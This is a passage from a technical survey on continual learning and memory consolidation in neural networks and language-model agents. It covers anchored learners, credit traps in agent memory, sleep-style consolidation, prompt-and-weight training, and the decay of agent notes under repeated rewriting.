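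*Local vs Global Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies continual learning methods by this difference. A local method approximates the old loss using information about the old solution, so the approximation is accurate only near that solution. It works if every later solution stays in the region where all the earlier approximations hold, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call the locality assumption. When they artificially increased the distance between solutions, local methods performed poorly. A global method approximates the old loss independently of the solution the learner reached, for instance by storing a random sample of the old examples. They add that a global approximation is not always more accurate, and a small or unrepresentative sample can also mislead a learner.

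*Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) reports an experiment that tested how far the parabola holds in a real network. It moved trained weights away from an old solution, both in random directions and along the directions of greatest curvature, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. The quadratic approximation held reasonably far from the solution and then broke down. On a task with rotated digits, it was generally more accurate when the network had trained with a low learning rate, which keeps the weights closer to where they started.

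The one-weight example also exaggerates the problem, because the learner can move in only one direction. Suppose there is a second weight $\phi$, starting at 0, that does not affect the old loss, and the new loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + \phi - 2)^2$. The anchored learner now keeps $\theta$ at −1 and moves $\phi$ to 3, and both losses are zero. Training on the new loss alone would have moved both weights by 1.5 and raised the old loss to 0.56, so here the anchor only helps. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove a general version: if the quadratic approximation is accurate and training on each task ends at a minimum of that task's loss, then a learner that has forgotten nothing so far avoids forgetting exactly when it moves in directions where the old losses are flat. Large networks usually have many such directions, although each new task can use some up (the section on regularisation covers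 how penalties accumulate over many tasks). An anchor is therefore most likely to trap a learner when the new task needs the same weights that the old one relied on.

### Weaker anchors

The obvious remedy is to weaken the anchor. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta+1)^2$, training ends at

$$\theta = \frac{2 - \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

and the true curvature corresponds to $\lambda = 8$.

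| Strength $\lambda$ | Final weight | Old loss $A$ | New loss $B$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 3.56 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.71 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

As the anchor weakens, the old loss rises to 1, falls to 0 and then climbs to 9. An engineer who lowered $\lambda$ from 8 to 4 and then to 2 would see the old loss rise each time and might well conclude that the anchor should be stronger. The loss near −1 gives no indication that the good setting is a sixteenth of the true curvature. Finding that setting requires testing the learner at the far solution on old data, and a learner that still has such data could also train on them.

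The learner that trains on $A + B$ goes over the same hump. Its old loss rises from 0 to 1 and falls back almost to 0, while the sum of the two losses falls throughout. Any rule that forbids every increase in the old loss would stop it near the start, even with perfect knowledge of $A$. The gradient test of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato would do this if enforced at each step, because the old and new gradients have opposite signs all the way from −1 to 0. In this example, old performance has to fall temporarily for the learner to reach the better solution.

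A learner without an anchor can also get trapped if the old data count for too much. When the new loss has half the weight of the old one, descent on $A + \tfrac{1}{2}B$ stops at about −0.73, this time at a true local optimum. The barrier to its right is only 0.07 high, so the noise from training on small batches might carry the learner over it. The anchored loss has a single minimum, at −0.67, so noise only scatters the learner around that point.

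### An anchor that follows the learner

The slow store of the previous section is an anchor that moves. Let the slow weight $s$ start at −1 and follow the learner by the one-line rule, $s \leftarrow s + \varepsilon(\theta - s)$, while the learner always sits at the minimum of $B(\theta) + 4(\theta - s)^2$. That minimum is $\theta = (2 + 8s)/9$, a ninth of the way from the slow weight to 2. The slow weight then creeps towards the learner, which lets the learner move a little further. At every step, the distance of both from 2 shrinks by a factor of $1 - \varepsilon/9$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner takes this course:

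| Step | Weight $\theta$ | Old loss $A$ | New loss $B$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 3.56 |
| 260 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 880 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,360 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 2,950 | 1.90 | 6.8 | 0.005 |

The learner leaves the poor solution, passes through the good one at 1, and continues towards 2, forgetting the old data. It would also approach 2 without an anchor, but sooner. The moving anchor contains no information about $A$ except where the learner has recently been, so it cannot make the learner stop at 1.

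The delay is still useful if the new data are temporary. After 50 steps the learner has only reached −0.52, and if the old data return then, training on them takes it back to −1. After more than 260 steps it has crossed the hump, and the old data would take it to 1 instead. In this example a long interruption leaves the learner at a better solution for the old data than a short one does, but only because the solution at 1 happens to lie on the way to 2.

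### Permanent traps and slow ones

If the anchor and its strength stay fixed, the learner settles where the forces balance, at $(2-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, and more training of the same kind does not move it. It can leave the poor solution only if that balance changes. Weighting the new data 16 times as heavily against the same penalty would move the learner to 1. Removing the anchor would also free it, but it would then continue to 2 and collapse.

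If the anchor follows the learner, the learner eventually leaves the poor solution, provided that the new data keep pulling it away. Halving the remaining distance takes about $0.69(1+\lambda)/\varepsilon$ steps, which is 623 steps here, compared with 69 for a slow weight that follows a learner already at 2. The delays from a stronger anchor and a slower store therefore multiply. If a run ends sooner, a slow trap looks the same as a permanent one. The policy-consolidation agent of Kaplanis and colleagues may have been in such a slow trap early in training, when its hidden networks were all copies of an untrained policy.

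Consolidation can also slow changes to the weights without pulling them toward any particular value. If it multiplies every step by a factor $\rho$, training on $B$ still ends at 2 but takes about $1/\rho$ times as many steps. The learner is stuck permanently only if $\rho$ falls to zero.

In *Local Pheromone Network*, Fu, Chen and Li (2026) built a small network with hardening of this type. Each connection carries a short-term and a long-term trace of how much the network has used it. A connection hardens when it takes part in an update, provided that the loss is low and falling and the connection's long-term trace is above a threshold. The more it has hardened, the smaller its later updates are, down to a set minimum. Fu and colleagues trained the network on one task, then on a second that used the same connections and outputs with the opposite targets.

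Without consolidation, the network learned the second task to a loss of 0.02, but its loss on the first rose from almost zero to 2.14. With deliberately strong consolidation, the first task ended at 0.20 and the second at 2.13. The combined loss was 2.16 without consolidation and 2.33 with it, so consolidation affected mainly which task the network did badly on. The tasks' targets contradict each other, so no setting of these weights could have served both. The result therefore clearly shows the trade-off, but it does not show that consolidation kept the network from a better solution.

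When Fu and colleagues gave the two tasks separate inputs and outputs, training on the second raised the loss on the first by only about 7%. They conclude that when tasks really conflict, the network needs to route them to different parts of itself or soften old connections in a controlled way. They describe their experiments as behavioural probes of a prototype. The tests were small and used synthetic data, without repeated runs or a comparison against other continual learning methods.

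### Entrenchment

A network can also become hard to change without a consolidation mechanism. Mermillod and colleagues attribute the entrenchment of early words in their simulations to the shape of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that kept each unit's output $y$ between 0 and 1 in older networks. Backpropagation multiplies a unit's error by the slope of this curve, $y(1-y)$, which is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the output is 0.99. If the right output is 0, a unit at 0.5 passes back a correction of $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$. A unit at 0.99 has a larger error but passes back only $0.99 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.01$, about a thirteenth as much.

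Early training drives outputs towards 0 and 1, where the curve is flat, so items that arrive later have difficulty changing the settled weights. The network can recover in principle, but this takes a very long time. In 1988, Fahlman proposed fixing this by adding a constant to the slope. With a constant of 0.1, the correction at an output of 0.99 grows about elevenfold. In simulations by Mermillod and colleagues, the value of this constant determined whether early words kept their advantage. They also found that the same flat regions protected the network, because later training caused much less catastrophic forgetting once the weights had become entrenched.

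Adults process words they learned young faster and more accurately than words they learned later, in picture naming and several other tasks. The mechanism in the simulations is one possible cause, and Mermillod and colleagues name others, including competition between items and a loss of spare resources. The flat-spot explanation also depends on how the network's error is measured. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification today, the slope cancels out at the output units, so a badly wrong output gets a large correction. Entrenchment in this narrow sense differs from the broader loss of plasticity in modern networks.

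### When behaviour chooses the data

The two-loss learner receives the new data whatever it does, but an agent that acts on what it has consolidated may never collect the data that would correct it. Suppose one route to a goal succeeds 60% of the time and another 90%, and an agent starts with an estimate of 50% for each and always takes the route with the higher estimate. If it happens to take the first route and its estimate for that route rises towards 60%, it will keep taking it. More trips confirm that the estimate for the first route is right, but the estimate for the better route stays at 50%. An anchor that follows the learner doesn't help, because it follows the same behaviour. Occasional trips along the other route would be enough to correct the agent's estimate.

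Exploration can fail, however, when the agent cannot tell which of its memories deserves the credit for a success. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, study agents built on a language model whose weights never change. The agent learns by storing records of past attempts. For each new task it retrieves several records, partly by similarity and partly by a learned value $Q$, and puts them in the model's context. After the task, every retrieved record is moved towards the same reward $r$:

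$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

Take one record. Let $v^0$ be the success rate the agent would have without it and $v^1$ the rate with it, for the same tasks and the same other records. The record's real contribution is $v^1 - v^0$. But $Q$ approaches $\mu$, the success rate observed on the occasions when the agent retrieved the record, and these may be easy tasks or tasks on which other records did the work. The memory-reward trap occurs when

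$$v^1 - v^0 \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu - v^0 > 0$$

Suppose the record lowers the agent's success rate from 60% to 55%, but the agent succeeds 80% of the time when the record is retrieved, because a good record is usually retrieved with it. The record's value then rises from its initial 0.5 towards 0.8, even though the record does harm. A higher value makes retrieval more likely, and further successes keep the value high.

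More feedback does not cure this. If $\hat{Q}$ is the average reward over $n$ retrievals and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward, the expected squared error against the true rate $v^1$ is

$$(\mu - v^1)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

In the example, the first term is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The second falls from 0.01 after 16 retrievals to 0.0001 after 1,600, so the agent's confidence in the wrong number increases.

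Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 operating-system tasks by emptying 10% of the records from the first round of training. The titles remained, so the agent could still retrieve them, but they contained no usable advice. They compared MemRL, an earlier method that learns a separate value for every record, with a version of MemRL that gives rarely used records a bonus, and with their own design. After ten rounds the results were:

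| Method | Success rate | Positive updates per empty record | Empty records left in memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with exploration bonus | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

The bonus almost doubled the undeserved credit. Its effect on success is far less certain, because a difference of 0.8 points on 500 tasks is only four tasks. The empty records also multiplied, because retrieving one in MemRL led the agent to store another with the same empty operation.

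RoMeRL keeps at most four records for each task. The two consolidated records are the most efficient success so far and the failed attempt that has proved most useful. The other two follow recent changes and hold the first success after a failure and the latest failure. New records replace old ones, which removed most of the empty records within three rounds. A small memory alone does not explain RoMeRL's better result, because a version of MemRL with the same limit scored 80.6% on the operating-system tasks without added noise, compared with 82.4% for RoMeRL.

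Replacement lets the agent eventually leave a trap that would otherwise reinforce itself. If each update replaces a good record with a bad one with probability at most $c$, and a bad one with a good one with probability at least $r_b$, then in the long run at most a fraction $c/(c + r_b)$ of the places hold bad records, and a bad record lasts at most $1/r_b$ updates on average. With $c = 0.05$ and $r_b = 0.2$, these bounds are a fifth of the places and five updates. Nobody has measured these probabilities for the real agent, which would require running the same task with and without each record. RoMeRL still gives all retrieved records the same reward, so it shortens the time spent in the trap but doesn't correct how credit is assigned to each record.

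Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of memory in a simpler test. An agent chose among ten actions, one of which succeeded 95% of the time and the others 5%. The best action stayed the same for 100 turns, changed three times at intervals of 25 turns, and then returned to the original for another 100. Each agent could remember two actions. Over 500 random seeds, a fully consolidated agent, which kept the two actions with the most total successes, was slow to adapt to each change. An agent that kept the two most recent successes adapted 44% faster, but it took 50% longer to recover when the original action came back, because it had overwritten its memory of that action. An agent with one memory of each kind adapted 42% faster than the fully consolidated agent and recovered 74% faster.

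### Training on one's own best answers

A learner that trains on a selection of its own output is also choosing its data. In *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It*, Ono Filho (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter language model write short programs for online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. A checker measured each program's excess, the percentage by which its bin count exceeded a lower bound. A classic rule called best fit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. The test problems used many small items, for which simple rules can beat best fit by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

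In each of five cycles, the model wrote candidates, the checker picked about 40 of the best, and Ono Filho trained a small set of added weights on them. A control group trained on the same number of randomly chosen valid candidates. On problems not used in training, the average excess ended at 3.9% with selection, 5.6% for the untrained model and 7.0% for the random control. The better of the two classic rules, best fit and first fit, scored about 3.1%. Of the selected group's candidates, 72% matched that score exactly, compared with 20% for the untrained model.

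Three new repetitions of the whole procedure lowered the average excess by 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9 points compared with the untrained model. In all three, the best candidate exactly matched the classic rule. None of the selected group's 432 valid candidates beat the classic rule on its own problem set, but one of the untrained model's 147 did, as did 14 of the random control's 529, by at most 0.4 points. At the random control's rate, the selected group would have produced about 11. The selection of programs that had already scored well therefore probably kept the model at the classic rule's level, since training on its own output was not enough to do so. In the original run, 37 of the 40 programs in the last training set were of two kinds, both favouring tightly filled bins.

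Ono Filho also tried two ways of keeping the unusual candidates. One trained on the best program of each behavioural type, and the other trained the model away from copies of best fit. Both restored variety, but the average got worse and the model found fewer good exceptions on unfamiliar kinds of problem. On those problems, 1 of the untrained model's 18 valid candidates beat the classic rules, compared with 5 of 156 from the model trained on selected programs. The trained model had a lower success rate but more successes in total, because it wrote many more valid candidates. With counts this low, either comparison could easily change.

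The study is small. It has one author, used one 8-billion-parameter model in the main runs and about 40 training examples per cycle, and had little room for improvement over the classic rule. A later run with different software, higher numerical precision and three cycles did not reproduce even the improvement in the average, for unknown reasons. Its results ranged from 0.9 points better to 0.6 points worse than the untrained model. The ceiling repeated well in the original setup, but the study does not show that it holds in others.

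### What a learner would need in order never to be trapped

The anchored learner at −1 failed because it had discarded the fact that 1 was also a solution to the old task. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, turn this kind of failure into a general theorem. They start from a pass mark for each task, such as a loss below some limit. Let $S_i$ be the set of all weights that pass task $i$. After $t$ tasks, an optimal learner must hold weights that lie in every one of these sets:

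$$\theta_t \in S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t$$

The proofs also use the learner to detect when no such weights exist, so an optimal learner is best understood as one that either finds a common solution or reports that none exists.

In the two-loss example, suppose a weight passes the old task if its loss there is at most 0.1, and passes the new task if its loss there is at most 0.5. Weights from −1.15 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 1.15 then pass the old task, and weights from 1 to 3 pass the new one, so weights from 1 to 1.15 pass both. But a learner that remembers only the parabola around −1 would calculate that only weights from −1.16 to −0.84 pass the old task, and would wrongly conclude that no weight passes both. If the new task had pulled towards −2 instead, the learner would have needed the negative range. Since it cannot know which task will come next, it has to remember both ranges.

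The memory theorem generalises this argument. Knoblauch and colleagues group weights that pass exactly the same tasks. They show that an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every group that has passed all the tasks so far, and they call this ability perfect memory. It is not the same as storing every example, although a learner that stored them all could work out again which weights pass. The proof assumes that future tasks can be varied enough to single out any one group. If tasks resemble each other, many distinctions between groups will never matter, and a learner can safely forget them.

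*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* later reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It proves that a learner given $k$ tasks in sequence needs memory that grows in proportion to $k$ in the worst case, even if its predictor can take any form.

The other half of the theorem concerns computing time. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient way to solve it would also provide efficient ways to solve many other problems for which none are known. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that an optimal learner must be able to decide whether two sets of solutions overlap, and that this is NP-hard if the sets can be arbitrary polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. Their everyday example is linear models with a limit on each prediction error.

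The argument for polytopes has a gap, because an optimal learner needs only one point in the intersection. The argument relies on *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* (Tiwary, 2008), which proves that listing all the faces or corners of an intersection can be NP-hard. When inequalities describe the polytopes, as they do for the linear models, *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the intersection of two polytopes* notes that combining the two lists of inequalities describes the intersection. Finding a point that satisfies them all is then a linear programme, which can be solved efficiently, so a linear learner that keeps its old data can find a common solution.

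Knoblauch and colleagues extend their claim to neural networks by arguing that a network's solution sets are at least as hard to intersect as polytopes, so that step does not establish hardness either. Their theorem also covers another family of shapes, tropical hypersurfaces, for which they cite a separate proof. Finding common solutions for neural networks may still be hard, but even a sound proof would show only that the worst case is hard. As they point out, many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees.

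In practice, the memory argument matters more than the computing-time argument. Knoblauch and colleagues think it explains why methods that store or regenerate old examples have done better in comparisons than methods that penalize changes to weights. The theorem shows that a summary of a single solution leaves out the other solutions the old data would have allowed. It doesn't rank two imperfect methods, and a poor sample of old data could do worse than a good penalty.

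## Consolidation in language models and agents

Most of what a language model knows is in its weights, which usually stay fixed after release. It can still pick up facts and instructions from its context, the text it is currently reading, but it loses them when the context ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, the condition that left HM unable to form lasting new memories.

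### Where a language model can store what it learns

A language model's context is its fastest memory to update. An agent can also keep notes on its past attempts, as RoMeRL does. These notes last longer than the context and don't change the weights. The main weights are the slowest memory to update, because training them takes a lot of compute and can affect everything the model does.

Small added weight sets lie between the notes and the main weights. A common kind, the low-rank adapter, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

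$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the adapter contains 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose using these stores together. The context serves as working memory, a separate long-term memory learns quickly from experience, and occasional updates distil its contents into the main weights. The proposal is untested, and they warn that existing designs often only move the problem to the memory store. A store of separate records either grows without limit or loses information when compressed, and a memory that is itself a trained network can suffer catastrophic forgetting.

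### Layers that update at different rates

Most language models are transformers, which contain two main kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from across the context, and feed-forward layers hold much of what the model learned in training. Behrouz and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a scale of update rates. The attention layers' memory changes with every token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. To fill the gap, they replace each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks, which they call a continuum memory system:

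$$y_t = \text{MLP}_k(\cdots \text{MLP}_2(\text{MLP}_1(x_t)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $y_t$ the output. Block $\ell$ collects gradients over $C_\ell$ inputs and then applies them all at once, with learning rate $\eta_\ell$:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{\text{last } C_\ell \text{ inputs}} \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_\ell; x_t)$$

Suppose three blocks have chunk lengths $C_\ell$ of 10, 100 and 1,000. Over 1,000 inputs, the first block updates 100 times, the second ten times and the third once. A burst of 50 misleading inputs changes the first block within ten inputs, but supplies only 5% of the gradients in the third block's next update.

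In the two-speed update, the slow weight follows the fast one, whereas each block here has its own gradients. Infrequent updates can still be large. With equal learning rates, the third block's single step sums 1,000 gradients, so its learning rate matters as much as its timing.

### The sleep procedure

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Models Need Sleep* that this chain only postpones forgetting, because it has to fit new knowledge into the same number of weights. Knowledge can also disappear when the blocks update at the same time, as they do at every 1,000th input in the example above. In the paper's method, the model therefore stops taking in data whenever a block is due to update, and moves what that block holds into the next slower one before updating it.

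Suppose a block that updates every 1,000 inputs sits before one that updates every 10,000. The model then sleeps ten times for each update of the slower block. Every block contains several sub-networks, or experts, and a router that picks among them for each input. Consolidation takes four steps:

1. Compute the faster block's next update from its accumulated gradients, without applying it.
2. Add a small low-rank expert to the slower block.
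3. Train only this new expert, so that the model with the update (the student) behaves like the model without it (the teacher).
4. Apply the update, switch on the new expert, and clear the low-rank experts that earlier sleeps added to the faster block.

The third step uses no outside data. The student writes text, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained only this way had the teacher's knowledge but imitated the teacher weakly. They therefore also have the student continue passages from the teacher's text and reward it for matching the original in meaning and wording. To score wording, they divide the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtract the result from one. Twenty edits in 100 tokens give 0.8, and the score drops to zero above a set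 number of edits.

The new expert stores what the update would otherwise have erased. Since the teacher is the model's own earlier state, the procedure preserves the model's errors along with its knowledge. Like adaptive resonance theory, it avoids overwriting by using spare capacity. That capacity is limited, since developers can build in the extra experts from the start and keep them switched off until they are needed during a sleep.

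In a second phase, dreaming, the model trains on text it writes itself. It writes several candidate texts about a passage or task, with a randomly chosen expert mixed in for variety. The procedure selects the most promising texts by their gradients, adds a few at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It rewards a text if the copy trained on it does better on the task, and the model learns to write texts that earn rewards. Unlike consolidation, dreaming therefore needs an outside measure of success.

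In one test, models answered questions about passages they had trained on but could no longer see. The comparison included SEAL, the earlier method that dreaming builds on.

| Method | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |

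Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the sleep procedure beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 2.3 and 4.2 points. On abstract puzzles with eight held-out tasks, the full procedure solved 80% and SEAL solved 72.5%.

Behrouz and colleagues also tested the consolidation phase on competition mathematics. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 73.8% to 79.2% on one exam, and by 0.9 and 3.7 points on two others. Without the added expert, scores were about one point lower on each exam, so most of this benefit came from how the student trains rather than from its extra capacity.

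The most direct evidence on forgetting comes from a translation test in which models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training. A model that relied only on its context translated much worse after learning both in sequence than after learning either separately. Models with more consolidation stages forgot less, and with three stages the drop in performance almost disappeared. In tests on long documents, updating the slowest memory more often made results worse, as expected from the stability-plasticity trade-off.

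Google Research's October 2026 post *The sleep framework* presents the procedure as a way for models to keep integrating new facts while reducing catastrophic forgetting. The translation test supports this for a sequence of two languages. Much longer sequences would be a harder test, because each sleep uses another expert and the model eventually runs out of them.

### Prompts as fast weights

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt as the fast store and the main weights as the slow one. The prompt here is the set of instructions that accompanies every problem. The method, Fast-Slow Training, trains the weights by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a checker that scores the model's answers. A separate procedure, GEPA, improves the prompts by having a second language model read attempts and propose edits. GEPA keeps several prompts that do well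 on different problems.

At the start of each cycle, GEPA revises the prompts, using the current model and the problems from the next six training steps. The prompts then stay fixed while the weights take those six steps. The model makes eight attempts at every problem, divided equally among four or eight prompts. An attempt with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

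where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. All the prompts share one average, so a good answer under one prompt counts against poor answers under another. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

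In this cycle, the prompts hold part of what the task requires, so the weights have less to learn. No step copies the prompts into the weights. Tiwari and colleagues also tried explicit consolidation, training the model to produce without a prompt what it produces with one. This did better than the prompts alone but levelled off well below Fast-Slow Training.

The main tests used eight-billion-parameter models on three tasks. In CodeIO, the model gives the output of a Python function. In HoVer-hard, it writes a search query to find the Wikipedia pages needed to check a claim. The third task is mathematics. Fast-Slow Training matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. Curves fitted to the scores also levelled off higher than for reinforcement learning alone, at 47.4% against 43.0% on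 CodeIO and 25.0% against 17.3% on HoVer-hard. Each step requires more computation, however, and took about twice as long on CodeIO. Fast-Slow Training still needed fewer total attempts to match reinforcement learning on every task.

Fast-Slow Training benefits from alternating between prompt and weight updates. It reached 43.7% on CodeIO, but when Tiwari and colleagues optimised the prompt only once and then trained the weights with it, the model scored 41.5%, about the same as with reinforcement learning alone (41.4%). Updating the prompt less often took less compute but also reduced accuracy. When the interval between prompt updates increased from six steps to 48, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.9% on CodeIO and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard.

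The weights also come to depend on the prompts. After 650 steps on CodeIO, the model scored 43.1% with its optimised prompt and 25.1% without it, while a model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% with no optimised prompt. In the theory of McClelland and colleagues, a consolidated memory eventually survives the loss of the hippocampus, but here the model would lose much of its ability without the prompt, which serves as its fast store.

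### Learning a second and third task

To test plasticity, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on one task with either reinforcement learning alone or Fast-Slow Training, then trained them all on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning for 400 steps. When the first task was mathematics, the reinforcement-learning model fell to about 0% on HoVer-hard within 40 steps and stayed there, while the Fast-Slow model learned almost as well as one with no earlier task. When the first task was physics, the gap was much smaller, at 19.9% against 24.2%.

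Tiwari and colleagues attribute the preserved plasticity to smaller changes in the model, measured by the KL divergence between the token probabilities of the trained and base models. At equal scores, Fast-Slow Training reduced this drift by up to 70% on some tasks. On mathematics, though, the two methods drifted equally far for a given score, and almost all of the improvement came from the weights rather than the prompts. Smaller drift therefore does not explain the largest difference in plasticity, which appeared after training on mathematics, the task where the prompts contributed least.

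The collapse to 0% may also reflect a lack of training signal rather than a loss of plasticity in the usual sense. When a model fails every attempt, each attempt gets an advantage of zero, so the model has nothing to learn from even if its weights could still change normally. In a separate path-finding test with very rare rewards, reinforcement learning alone stayed near zero for about 250 steps, while Fast-Slow Training began to improve around step 50 because its prompts produced the first successes. Training the collapsed model on a task where it still earned some rewards would show whether it had lost the ability to learn or only lacked rewards to learn from.

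A longer test ran through HoVer, CodeIO and physics without a break, with 200 steps for each. On CodeIO, the second task, reinforcement learning alone started at 18.5% and peaked at 21.1%. Fast-Slow Training ended that stage at 39.8%, having come close to its peak after about 80 steps. Tiwari and colleagues also added three variants of reinforcement learning and tested every model again after the third task:

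| Method | CodeIO accuracy after all three tasks |
|---|---:|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 20.4% |
| With replay (20% of each batch from earlier tasks) | 19.1% |
| With a KL penalty for drifting from the base model | 20.2% |
| With one prompt optimisation per task | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

All five methods kept HoVer at 44% to 46%, so there was little forgetting for replay or the penalty to prevent. The difficulty was in learning CodeIO, which neither method addresses. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well replay would work on a sequence that causes real forgetting, and it included only one penalty strength. Optimising the prompt once per task closed about two-thirds of the gap but, unlike Fast-Slow Training, required knowing when the task changed.

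Part of the CodeIO stall may be slow learning. A fresh model trained by reinforcement learning alone reached 39.7% after 500 steps, but the fair comparison is with a fresh model after 200. When the order was physics, CodeIO and HoVer, reinforcement learning alone again did badly on CodeIO, scoring 23.8% against 37.1% for Fast-Slow Training, but it finished ahead on HoVer, with 49.0% against 45.6%. In a stream of six smaller tasks, both methods learned every task, and Fast-Slow Training averaged 4.5 points higher, mostly because of a single task. The severe failures therefore depend on the combination of tasks, and models trained by reinforcement learning alone do not always lose their ability to learn new ones.

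### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Many agents consolidate memories without changing the model's weights. After each task, a language model rewrites the agent's notes into more general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeated rewriting can damage notes even when all the experience behind them is correct.

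Their clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without notes. Zhang and colleagues then had it build notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. When it consolidated all the solutions in one update, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes.

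Ten repetitions on a wider set of 33 puzzles confirmed the decline. Average success was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The model had been able to solve all 33 puzzles without notes, so selection may slightly inflate the 58.5% figure, but it cannot explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

The tasks stayed the same throughout, so this is not catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense of new data displacing old. In the two-speed update, repeating the same value brings the slow weight closer to it. Repeatedly rewriting text doesn't guarantee similar convergence, because each version is based on the last, including its errors. The agent here also turns good records into bad ones, whereas in the memory-reward trap it overvalues a bad record.

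One of the three mechanisms Zhang and colleagues identify is that the model sometimes groups experiences that do not belong together. Agents free to manage their own records took 71 steps, or 568 examples, to store all six puzzle types, whereas agents forced to consolidate every eight examples often merged different types into one lesson.

Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In a simulated household, lessons from picking up and placing objects interfered with a similar task that required cleaning the object first. In a test with 15 science tasks, a language model labelled which entries in the notes were overgeneralised. These entries accumulated about five times as fast in notes kept across all the tasks as in notes written separately for each task.

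The third mechanism is overfitting. After repeated consolidation of one narrow family of puzzles, the model could still solve the exact puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations.

To find out which part of the update does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see and do while writing notes:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
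| Only add notes, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records without consolidation | 76.6% |

Banning edits but allowing deletion raised accuracy by 20.8 points. Among models that could only add notes, hiding the earlier notes raised accuracy by 20.0 points. Editing old notes and being influenced by them therefore reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Even the best form of note-taking was 6.6 points less accurate than using the raw records, because the first summary already leaves out some information.

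Keeping raw records was also the best remedy. Agents that could choose whether to consolidate kept mostly raw records and did about twice as well as agents forced to consolidate. Switching consolidation off altogether worked as well as giving agents the choice, or better. Grouping experiences by task before summarising them helped too. On AppWorld, however, which tests agents on everyday apps, the best consolidation method beat raw records by three or four points with two of the four models tested.

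Stronger models did not escape the decline. Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full control of their own memory:

| Model | Without memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring from the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the decline, but it does not explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below their scores without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its notes at the end.

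### Consolidating notes offline

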